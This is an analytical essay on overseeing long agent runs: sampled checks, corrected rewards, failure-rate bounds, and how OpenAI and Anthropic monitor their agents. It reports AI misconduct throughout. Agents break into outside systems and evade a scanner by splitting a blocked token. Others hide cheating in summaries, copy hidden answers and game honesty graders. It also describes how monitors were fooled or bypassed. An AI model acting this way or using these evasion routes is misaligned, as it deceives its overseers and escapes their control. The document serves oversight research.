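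The same method, with written answers in place of clips, became the standard way to train chat assistants on human feedback. But people needed only three to five seconds to compare two clips, and no one can judge a 12-hour agent run that fast. On the game Q\*bert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing. A single window of a trajectory can be confusing to an overseer in much the same way.

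### When the reward model meets something new

A reward model can only generalise from the episodes that someone labelled. Christiano and colleagues (2017) also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. The early comparisons presumably contained no such volleys, so the reward model had not learned to penalise them. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) still describes such reward models as vulnerable to a policy that exploits their mistakes, especially when the policy's behaviour drifts from the training data.

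Fresh labels help, but they can arrive late. Suppose the invoicing agent's trick of storing the expected total as a "legacy price" appears in one episode in 1,000, and the overseer checks a random 1% of episodes. On average, it will check one containing the trick every 100,000 episodes. Meanwhile, the reward model scores the trick highly because the tests pass, so training makes it more common. Once the trick appears in a tenth of episodes, the overseer will check one containing it about every 1,000 episodes. Random checks will therefore catch a bad behavior that spreads, but perhaps only after the policy has learned it thoroughly.

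### Correcting a cheap score

There is a way to use a cheap score on every episode without inheriting its mistakes on average. Let c be the cheap score, v the verdict of the full check, and f the probability that an episode gets the full check. Let z be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The policy then receives the reward

c + (z/f)·(v − c)

Since z equals 1 with probability f, the average of z/f is 1. The average reward is therefore c + (v − c) = v, however inaccurate c is. This holds as long as episodes are chosen at random, independently of v and c.

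When the invoicing agent cheats, c is 1 because the tests pass, and v is 0. If the overseer checks 1% of episodes, 99 out of 100 cheating episodes get a reward of 1 and the one it checks gets 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99, so the average reward is 0.

The drawback is noise. For given values of c and v, the only random part is z, whose variance is f(1 − f). Multiplying z by (v − c)/f multiplies its variance by (v − c)²/f², so the correction adds a variance of

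((1 − f)/f)·(v − c)²

At f = 10% that is 9 times the squared gap between the two scores, and at f = 1% it is 99 times. Where the cheap score is right, the correction adds no noise. For a given f, the added noise therefore depends on how often the cheap score is wrong and by how much. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, policies trained with a cheap grader improved nearly as much as those trained with the best grader they used, which suggests that the gap can be small on some tasks.

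To estimate how much sampling saves, suppose a pass-or-fail reward has a 50% pass rate, and so a variance of 0.25, and a free score is wrong in 5% of episodes. If a fraction f of episodes is checked, the corrected reward has a variance of 0.20 + 0.05/f, so the developer needs more episodes to learn the average reward to the same precision. The total cost is proportional to this variance times the cost per episode, 1 + f·r, where r is the cost of a check relative to the cost of running an episode. It is lowest when f = 0.5/√r. The figures in the table are illustrative calculations.

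| Cost of one full check (r) | Best share of episodes to check | Compute saved compared with checking all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 (tree with short verdicts) | 63% | 4% |
| 2.2 (tree with long reasoning) | 34% | 24% |
| 10 (Christiano's example) | 16% | 52% |
| 625 (prefix reading, 5,000 windows) | 2% | 77% |

So sampling is hardly worthwhile when the overseer is a tree with short verdicts. Even at r = 10, checking only 1% of episodes would be a mistake, because averaging out the noise would take so many extra episodes that training would cost about twice as much as it would with every episode checked. The noise in a policy update is not quite the same as the noise in an average reward, but the two should rise and fall together.

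Group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, also spoils the correction. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses this algorithm, which subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, of eight attempts at the invoicing bug, two are honest successes, one is the cheat and five fail. Without the division, the cheat has an average weight of −0.25, which is correct. With the division, the cheat gets +1.29 in the 99% of cases where nobody checks it. In the remaining 1%, the −99 reward inflates the standard deviation so much that the weight is only −2.65. The average is about +1.25, so training would reinforce the cheat. A developer who wants to use corrected rewards has to drop the division, or at least keep the corrections out of it. Capping extreme rewards,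 another common way to stabilise training, spoils the correction in a similar way.

Statisticians use the same idea, called prediction-powered inference, to estimate averages. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. An overseer could use it to track how well a policy performs overall. Suppose a cheap judge accepts 90% of a million episodes, and full checks on 10,000 other episodes show that it wrongly accepts 6% of them and wrongly rejects 1%. The corrected success rate is 90% − 6% + 1% = 85%. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.26 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for the full checks alone. Adding the judge's scores therefore makes the estimate as precise as one from about 18,600 full checks alone.

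### Experiments with answers to only some questions

Researchers have recently trained language models with the true reward available for only part of the data. *DE-Venus* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that verified answers are expensive and both automatic and existing labels may be wrong. Most of the experiments use mathematics questions, where the correct answers are the expensive part.

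In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that averaged 19.0% on six benchmarks before training. Its average reached 39.4% with true answers to 1,000 questions, 43.1% with 4,000, and 45.5% with 45,000. Training with 1,000 answers therefore produced 77% of the improvement that 45,000 did.

They also added questions without answers. A popular substitute for the missing answer is the one that most of the model's own attempts agree on. Mixing 3,000 such questions with the 1,000 labelled ones lowered the average to 39.2%, and the best alternative substitutes raised it to only 40.0%. Yang and colleagues then made the training more selective. On each pass through the data, they recorded what share of attempts matched the true or majority answer. They kept the unlabelled questions on which this share developed as it did on the labelled ones. That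 raised the average to 42.6%. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions, the model scored 45.6%, practically the same as with 45,000 labels. (The abstract claims that it won on every benchmark, but the paper's own results show it slightly behind on AIME 2024 and AMC, two sets of competition problems.)

Wang and colleagues got a less encouraging result for random sampling. They gave three models of different sizes the true answers to 20% of the questions and used majority answers for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

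| Source of the rewards | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers to a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers to the 20% with the most disagreement | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| True answers to 20% chosen by trained classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers to all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

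Labelling a random 20% made practically no difference, because the wrong majority answers on the other 80% kept misleading the model. As it learned those answers, its attempts agreed on them more often, until training collapsed. Models did better when Wang and colleagues trained them on the labelled 20% alone, so training on bad scores can evidently be worse than leaving the unlabelled data out.

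The successful method uses two small classifiers, which take as input the model's internal state, the length of its responses and how much its answers agree. One predicts whether the majority answer is right. If it probably isn't, the other estimates how much the true answer would change the update. The method obtains true answers where the change would be largest, keeps the majority answers predicted to be right and drops the remaining questions. Part of its advantage therefore comes from dropping bad data rather than choosing better labels. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing questions by the actual size of the change, which requires knowing all the answers in advance, but they still trained on every other majority answer. With the largest model, this scored 39.5%, compared with 43.6% for the classifiers.

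A model judge's scores can also replace missing answers. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, combined true rewards with scores that a judge model produces from a single token. They report gains of 5 to 10 percentage points on several reasoning tasks and found that the true rewards stabilised training on the judge's scores. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to verify claims by breaking them into questions, and the developer sets the fraction of claims that have a known verdict. Four of its seven rewards don't need a verdict. On unlabelled claims, the other three use agreement among the model's own attempts instead.

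These results probably make sampling look better than it would be for an overseer. The correct answer to a mathematics question can be used to grade every attempt at it. If the policy makes eight attempts per question, 1,000 answers are enough to grade 8,000 episodes on each pass through the data, but an overseer's verdict on an agent run covers only that run. The experiments also measure only whether the final answers are right, so a policy that learned to cheat its way to correct answers would have done well in all of them.

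### What a clean sample rules out

For detection, the number of checks matters more than the share of episodes they cover. Suppose the policy does something seriously wrong in a fraction p of its episodes, and the overseer checks m of them at random. The chance that every checked episode is clean is (1 − p)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all m checks are clean, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The same reasoning determines the number of spot checks within one computation in the protocol of Chen and colleagues, except that there the checks cover individual answers.

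If 10,000 checked episodes contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a run of a million episodes could still contain up to about 300 failures. If the 530 checks from the 5% budget find no failures, 100,000 episodes could still contain up to about 570.

The bound means that the sample can't rule out 300 failures, not that 300 are likely. If the overseer checks 1% of episodes and ten contain a failure, it has a 10% chance of checking at least one of those ten. With 100 failures the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. The overseer would miss a single disastrous episode 99% of the time, and would still miss it half the time if it checked every second episode.

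The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same, which isn't true during training. If the overseer spreads 10,000 checks evenly over a run, only 1,000 of them fall in the last tenth. The bound for the policy at that stage is therefore 0.3%, ten times weaker than the bound from all 10,000 checks. Random checks have one advantage over a separate set of test tasks, which is that the overseer can choose the episodes after they finish, so the policy has no information while it is working about which ones will be checked.

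### Longer episodes and missed failures

With a fixed token budget, the sample shrinks as episodes get longer. A tree with short verdicts processes about 2.5 tokens for each token of the trajectory, so 10,000 checks of 50,000-token episodes take 1.26 billion tokens. The same budget covers only about 100 checks of 5-million-token episodes, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 3%. With prefix reading, token use grows with the square of episode length, so a budget that covers 10,000 checks of the short episodes covers only one check of a long one.

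How much this matters depends on whether risk is measured per token of work or per episode. If the policy does the same total work in 10,000 long episodes as in a million short ones, a 3% failure rate in the long episodes produces 300 failures, as does a 0.03% rate in the short ones. The tree therefore gives the same assurance per token at any length. But someone about to give an agent a week-long job cares about the risk in that one job, for which the assurance is a hundred times weaker than for a short one.

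An overseer that misses some failures weakens the bound further. If it recognises a fraction d of the failures it checks, a random check finds a failure with probability p·d, so m clean checks bound the failure rate at 3/(m·d). Andrade and colleagues tested some verifiers that detected only about half of all failures. The table shows how many failures a million episodes could still contain after a clean sample.

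| Clean checks | Overseer catches every failure | Overseer catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 60 |

This formula requires a value for d, which the developer can estimate by planting known failures among the episodes. The 3/m rule applies again, so an overseer that finds all 30 planted failures might still miss up to 10% of failures like them. For a kind of failure that the developer didn't think to plant, d could be zero, and then clean checks give no evidence about how often it occurs, even if the overseer checks every episode.

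If the overseer wrongly flags 1% of harmless episodes, 10,000 checks produce about 100 flags, and someone has to investigate them all before calling the sample clean. If one turns out to be a real failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/m.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether 300 undetected failures are acceptable depends on what one failure can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Any damage done before retraining must therefore be small and reversible. An AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people would not meet this condition.

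In his more formal version, the goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than ρ·k·√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can change the outcome, k is the number of decisions the system makes before training can respond to them, and T is the total number of decisions. The loss per decision then shrinks as 1/√T, so a system that makes 100 times as many decisions can lose ten times as much in total, but only a tenth as much per decision.

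Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano argues only that something similar probably holds there. The bound is also meaningless if ρ·k is large. A later improvement in the average doesn't help when one decision can ruin everything.

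Sampling works well as long as the stakes really are low, although it delays the developer's response to errors. Suppose a wrong invoice costs $50 to correct, 1% of a deployed agent's runs produce one, and the developer needs 20 caught cases to retrain the agent. If the overseer checks every run, it finds 20 cases in about 2,000 runs, and correcting them costs $1,000. If it checks only 1% of runs, it needs about 200,000 runs, and correcting the 2,000 wrong invoices they produce costs $100,000. The company might still prefer that to paying for checks on the other 198,000 runs, even at 50 cents each.

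The same calculation doesn't work for an agent that deletes the customer database and its backups, because the first failure does the damage before any average can improve. The overseer therefore can't rely on a sample and has to check every potentially irreversible action before the agent carries it out. Christiano treats such catastrophes as a separate problem and says it is less clear how to formulate them.

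Low-stakes situations can still be harmful. He describes a world in which every big change has to happen in thousands of small pieces. AI systems could still do great harm there if people couldn't understand what any of the pieces were for. Retraining corrects only mistakes that the overseer recognises, so an error it never recognises would persist however many episodes it checked.

### Fewer labels at a higher price

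If more checks don't help with failures the overseer can't recognise, a developer could make fewer checks and do each one better. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks discussions of oversight focus too much on actions so subtle that no one could judge them. He thinks the more important case is a model that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand with enough investigation. The developer then has to choose a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the check can find. Better oversight methods would produce more accurate judgements on the same budget.

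One researcher made a rough estimate that a model with plenty of training on short tasks might need only about a thousand labels on very long ones, or a few thousand. With a thousand labels, a budget of $2 million would allow $2,000 per label, enough for about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. The estimate assumes that what the model learned on short tasks carries over to long ones, and the researcher warned that relying on this would cause big problems if the model were scheming against its developers. He also doubted that anyone had started labelling with this much effort.

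A record of 1.7 million tokens fills about 2,300 pages, so to finish it in ten hours the engineer would have to read nearly four pages a minute. He would need a model to find the relevant passages for him, so even the expensive label would depend on checking the record in parts.

The same researcher suggested combining 1,000 excellent labels with hundreds of thousands of weak ones. One part of the reward model would learn to predict the weak label, and another would learn to predict the difference between the weak and strong labels. This is a learned version of the corrected reward, with a prediction of v − c replacing the occasional large correction. It is much less noisy, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, because the predicted difference can be wrong on unfamiliar episodes.

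For detection, it is harder to justify spending so much on each check. With $2 million, a developer could buy 1,000 checks at $2,000 that catch 95% of failures, or 100,000 checks at $20 that catch half. A clean result bounds the failure rate at 0.32% with the expensive checks and at 0.006% with the cheap ones. The cheap checks' bound is about 50 times tighter if they miss failures at random. But if they always miss some kind of failure, the expensive checks are better, since only they could find it. The developer could investigate which case is closer to the truth by having engineers recheck episodes that the cheap overseer has cleared.

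Careful labels also take time. If 100 employees each spent five days per label, 1,000 labels would take 50 days, and the policy might behave quite differently by then. This delay increases k in Christiano's bound, so slow, expensive labels are poorly suited to a policy that can do a lot of damage between updates.

### Letting a cheap first pass choose

Most checks in a random sample are of episodes where nothing went wrong. Suppose a million episodes contain 100 failures, and a quick first pass over all of them picks out the 10,000 most suspicious, including 80 of the failures. Fully checking those 10,000 would find about 80 failures, compared with an average of one if the 10,000 were chosen at random.

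Choosing a good sample is harder than this suggests, at least for training. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random. Wang and colleagues also found that choosing the questions with the most disagreement was no better overall than choosing at random, and that only the trained classifiers clearly helped.

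For detection, the main weakness of a first pass is that the overseer can't see what it missed. The 10,000 full checks would give the same results whether the other 990,000 episodes contained 20 failures or 20,000. To find out, the overseer has to check some unflagged episodes at random. If it reserves 1,000 of its 10,000 checks for this and they are all clean, the unflagged episodes could still contain about 3,000 failures. This bound is weak, but the overseer would have none without the random checks. Dropping the 1,000 least suspicious flagged episodes to make room would probably lose few of the 80 catches.

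Random checks matter for training too, because without them a policy could keep its reward for cheating by looking harmless to the first pass. The corrected reward solves this in principle if each episode gets its own probability of a full check, used in place of f in the formula. The average reward is still right as long as no probability is zero. For example, suspicious episodes could have a 50% chance of a full check and harmless-looking ones 0.1%. But when the overseer catches a cheat among the harmless-looking episodes, the correction is 1,000 times the gap between the scores, which would disrupt most training runs.

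Christiano similarly recommended that training include important decisions more often than they naturally occur and scale down their rewards to compensate. An overseer could likewise base the probability of checking an episode on how much damage it could do, and check every run that had access to the customer database.

If the overseer adjusts those probabilities based on what it finds, the usual error margins may no longer be valid. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, most work that combines judge scores with human labels assumes that earlier results don't influence which items get labels, though some recent extensions drop this assumption. The 3/m rule is safest when the random part of the sample stays random throughout.

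The compute for such a scheme looks manageable. By the operation count used for the cost ratio, reading every trajectory once with a model a tenth the size of the policy takes about 2.5% as much compute as the policy uses. Fully checking 1% of the episodes with a tree that uses long reasoning adds another 2.2%, so all the checking makes up about 4.5% of the compute for the policy and checking combined. This assumes that the small model can read a whole trajectory at once. For records of millions of tokens, it would also have to read in windows, and it would probably miss a number copied in one window from a test file opened in another.

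## What laboratories check in practice

OpenAI's monitoring of its own models resembles a cheap first pass over nearly everything, followed by a closer look at whatever that pass flags. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during similar tests. Most information about each company's monitoring comes from the company itself, but METR has tested parts of both systems, working with Redwood Research on OpenAI's.

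### From coding sessions to every run with tools

In March 2026, OpenAI was using a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to check the coding agents its employees use. The system read the agents' reasoning and tool use after a session ended and sent suspicious cases to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). But OpenAI ran no monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the Hugging Face breach began (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026).

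In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced mandatory monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. In its technical report on the breach, published the same month, OpenAI said it aimed to monitor all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) claimed that monitoring covered most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

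The two August documents differ somewhat in how they describe the earlier monitoring. One names frontier training runs as a focus, while the other says the monitoring concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much training went unmonitored.

"Coverage" in OpenAI's August design means that OpenAI monitors every such run, although only a fraction of them get anything like a full check. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the full sequence of events. If the classifiers flag nothing, no investigator examines the run.

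### Four layers and a random 5%

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a newer version with four layers:

- **Layer 0.** Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
- **Layer 1.** A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **Layer 2.** An investigative agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in isolation.
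- **Layer 3.** For sensitive workloads, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This helps the company estimate what the probes miss.

For frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a language model reads the record without probes screening it first. This gives much stronger coverage, because the record is read whether or not anything looks suspicious, but the review is still not a decomposition tree.

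### Whole trajectories, or one context at a time

OpenAI had already found that checking single actions wasn't enough. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for very long periods, that tried to use a login token a security scanner had blocked. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. This is a real case of misconduct made up of steps that each look harmless, as with the invoicing agent's copied total.

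In response, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the entire trajectory as it develops and can pause the session. The company tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour. OpenAI doesn't explain how the monitor reads a run that lasts days or weeks, or give the cost of monitoring.

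In the October system, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context, so a long run is split at the points where the agent summarised it. Diario TI reports that the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted.

When an agent's context starts afresh after each summary, the amount a reviewer has to read grows only in proportion to the length of the record. Suppose, for illustration, that the context holds 200,000 tokens and the record reaches 1.7 million. If the reviewer reads the context once before each summary, it needs about nine readings and sees each token once. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, so suppose instead that the reviewer reads each context five times as it fills up. That makes about 43 readings and 5.1 million tokens, or three times the record's length. Rereading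 the whole record so far at each of the same 43 points would take about 22 times its length.

But the pieces are very large. A 200,000-token window is 50 times as long as the windows in the invoicing example, and longer than the texts on which GPT-5 did much better when it could split the work.

A second weakness is that the policy writes the summaries. If the invoicing agent reads the test file before a summary and adds its "legacy prices" afterwards, the reviewer can connect the two only if the agent included the 118.00 in the summary. The investigative agent could find the test file in the full history, but it starts only after the reviewer flags something. In its technical report, OpenAI found that models had sometimes abused this kind of summarising to try to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders or monitors ultimately see,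 so the evidence remained in those logs.

### What 20% of inference compute buys

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. This seems to be the only published figure for how much compute such a system takes to run. OpenAI made the estimate before describing its October design, in which a reviewer model reads every frontier training run, so the current figure may well be higher.

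A tree with short verdicts and an overseer as large as the policy takes 250% of the inference compute, by the operation count used for the cost ratio. The table shows how many trajectories other methods could cover on OpenAI's budget. These figures are calculated and do not describe how OpenAI spends its budget.

| Method | Share of trajectories covered |
|---|---|
| Single reading by a model a fifth the policy's size | 100% |
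| Tree with short verdicts, overseer a tenth the size | 80% |
| Tree with short verdicts, equal size | 8% |
| Tree with long reasoning, equal size | 2.3% |

So the budget is enough for a small model to check most trajectories in parts, but an overseer as large as the policy could check only a small sample.

Monitoring that uses 20% as much compute as inference adds only 0.2 × ¼ = 0.05 to training compute, because generation is a quarter of the policy's operations in training. The oversight share is therefore just under 5%. It would be higher in hardware time. If generation takes 81% of the time, as it did in one stage of training for the smaller *CantoneseLLM v2* model, and monitoring takes a fifth as long as generation, the share is about 14%.

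Apollo Research says it intends to spend $10 million to $100 million on building monitors, not on running them. This development cost doesn't grow with the number of trajectories. Spread over a billion trajectories, $100 million would add ten cents to each, and over ten million it would add $10. Whether building or running a monitor costs more therefore depends on how many trajectories it checks.

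### Anthropic's samples and environments

Anthropic relied more on sampling. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the company's August risk report describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use is visible to the system, but publishes no percentages. It reviewed some of the traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and the cybersecurity incidents occurred in that traffic.

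At that rate, the chance of picking at least one of three transcripts is about 0.6%. Anthropic reported three incidents, though each may have left more than one transcript. The review was therefore almost certain to miss the incidents, however good the reviewing model was.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company has changed since:

| | Before the incidents | Since August |
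|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Usually a sample of transcripts, after the fact; some high-risk evaluations in real time | In internal cybersecurity evaluations, a real-time classifier that can block an action and end the task |
| Reinforcement learning | Automated review of training environments | A similar classifier in higher-risk environments as well |
| Internal agent use | After-the-fact review of coding agents | After-the-fact review of most other frontier agent use as well |

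Anthropic doesn't say what any of this costs or whether its reviewers read transcripts whole or in windows. The real-time classifier checks for a short list of events, such as an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. It doesn't check whether the agent did its task honestly.

Reviewing training environments is a different kind of check, and it may take much less work than checking trajectories. An environment is the task, tools and grader that a policy trains with, and the policy may attempt the same one many times. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts in each environment, and a thorough review of an environment takes as much work as 100 full checks of a trajectory. The review then takes a tenth as much work per attempt as a full check. If reviewers find that the tests reveal the expected answers, as in the invoicing example, the developer can fix the problem before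 any policy learns to exploit it.

Anthropic had automated this review for all environments, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. A person had to decide on each flag, and people sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

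Failing to catch such environments can do a lot of damage. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more so than the same model without this training. However, the model trained only on these environments, which would make up a much smaller share of an ordinary run. Reviewing environments reduces the need to check trajectories but doesn't remove it, because the review can't detect a policy that misbehaves in a sound environment.

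### Reading a very large record after the event

Investigators of the Hugging Face breach faced a far larger record than any used in published experiments on checking in parts. METR investigated about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 working weeks just to read them. METR published its findings on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so either several people or models shared the reading, or some items went unread.

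The agents' full trajectories would take far longer to check. If each ran to 1.7 million tokens, they would total about 2 billion, and splitting them like the invoicing run would take about a million window subcalls. At an assumed one cent each, the subcalls would cost $10,000, which is trivial next to the cost of the incident. Checking each trajectory separately would still miss anything that only makes sense across several of them, such as one agent sharing a password that another uses. Comparing every pair of the 1,200 agents would take about 720,000 comparisons.

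OpenAI used automated methods to review reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and evaluation episodes. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases had risen sharply. The company could search for these behaviours because the breach had shown it what to look for. By then, training had already rewarded some of them. For example, one agent was rewarded for copying a hidden reference program into its answer.

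Anthropic's experience suggests that the main obstacle was deciding to read the transcripts rather than the reading itself. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the company's own account is that its earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and reported the three incidents a week later, on 30 July.

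### Alarms instead of rewards

Under the proposal to check work in parts, the overseer's verdict usually feeds back into training. The companies are wary of doing this with a monitor that reads the reasoning of the model being trained, because the model could learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's training guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on this reasoning, but found that a fraction of its runs had done so by accident.

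A model's conduct can still affect its reward. OpenAI, for example, is adding reward models to its training runs to discourage unsafe behaviour. But the monitors in these systems that read everything mainly raise alarms, so their published costs and results are weak evidence of how well a policy would learn from their verdicts.

A developer can also respond to an alarm by returning to an earlier version of the policy. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding too many disclaimers in order to score well on honesty. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't learned these habits. No estimate of the cost per check includes the compute lost when a problem is found late.

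Alarms also take up staff time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity. If monitors wrongly triggered such an alert in one of every 10,000 episodes, a million episodes would produce 100 false alerts and up to 50 hours of urgent investigation. Küsters similarly argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor that can detect misconduct in one trajectory won't necessarily produce useful alerts across millions.

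The breach supports his view. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Diario TI reports that alerts outside frontier training still reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex traffic.

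OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The paper's guidelines include a live monitor that flags too much rather than too little, automatic pauses, and transcripts that an agent can't alter. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

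### What outside testers found

METR and Redwood tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. Diario TI reports that some of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed for months. Review came at the end of a turn, so an agent could also postpone it indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the two organisations reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

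METR's David Rein spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found that changing one software setting made the system much less likely to review an agent's traffic, and that very basic manipulation fooled the monitors. A bug also left calls to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of its work) unreviewed, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

These gaps are unrelated to how an overseer divides a trajectory. A developer that budgets for checking every episode also has to confirm that every episode reaches the overseer, for example by comparing the number of trajectories reviewed with the number the policy produced.

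The evidence that the current systems would do better comes mostly from the companies. When OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody independent has published a validation of this test, and OpenAI had studied the incident closely before running it. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through DNS queries, the lookups that translate website names into addresses. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.
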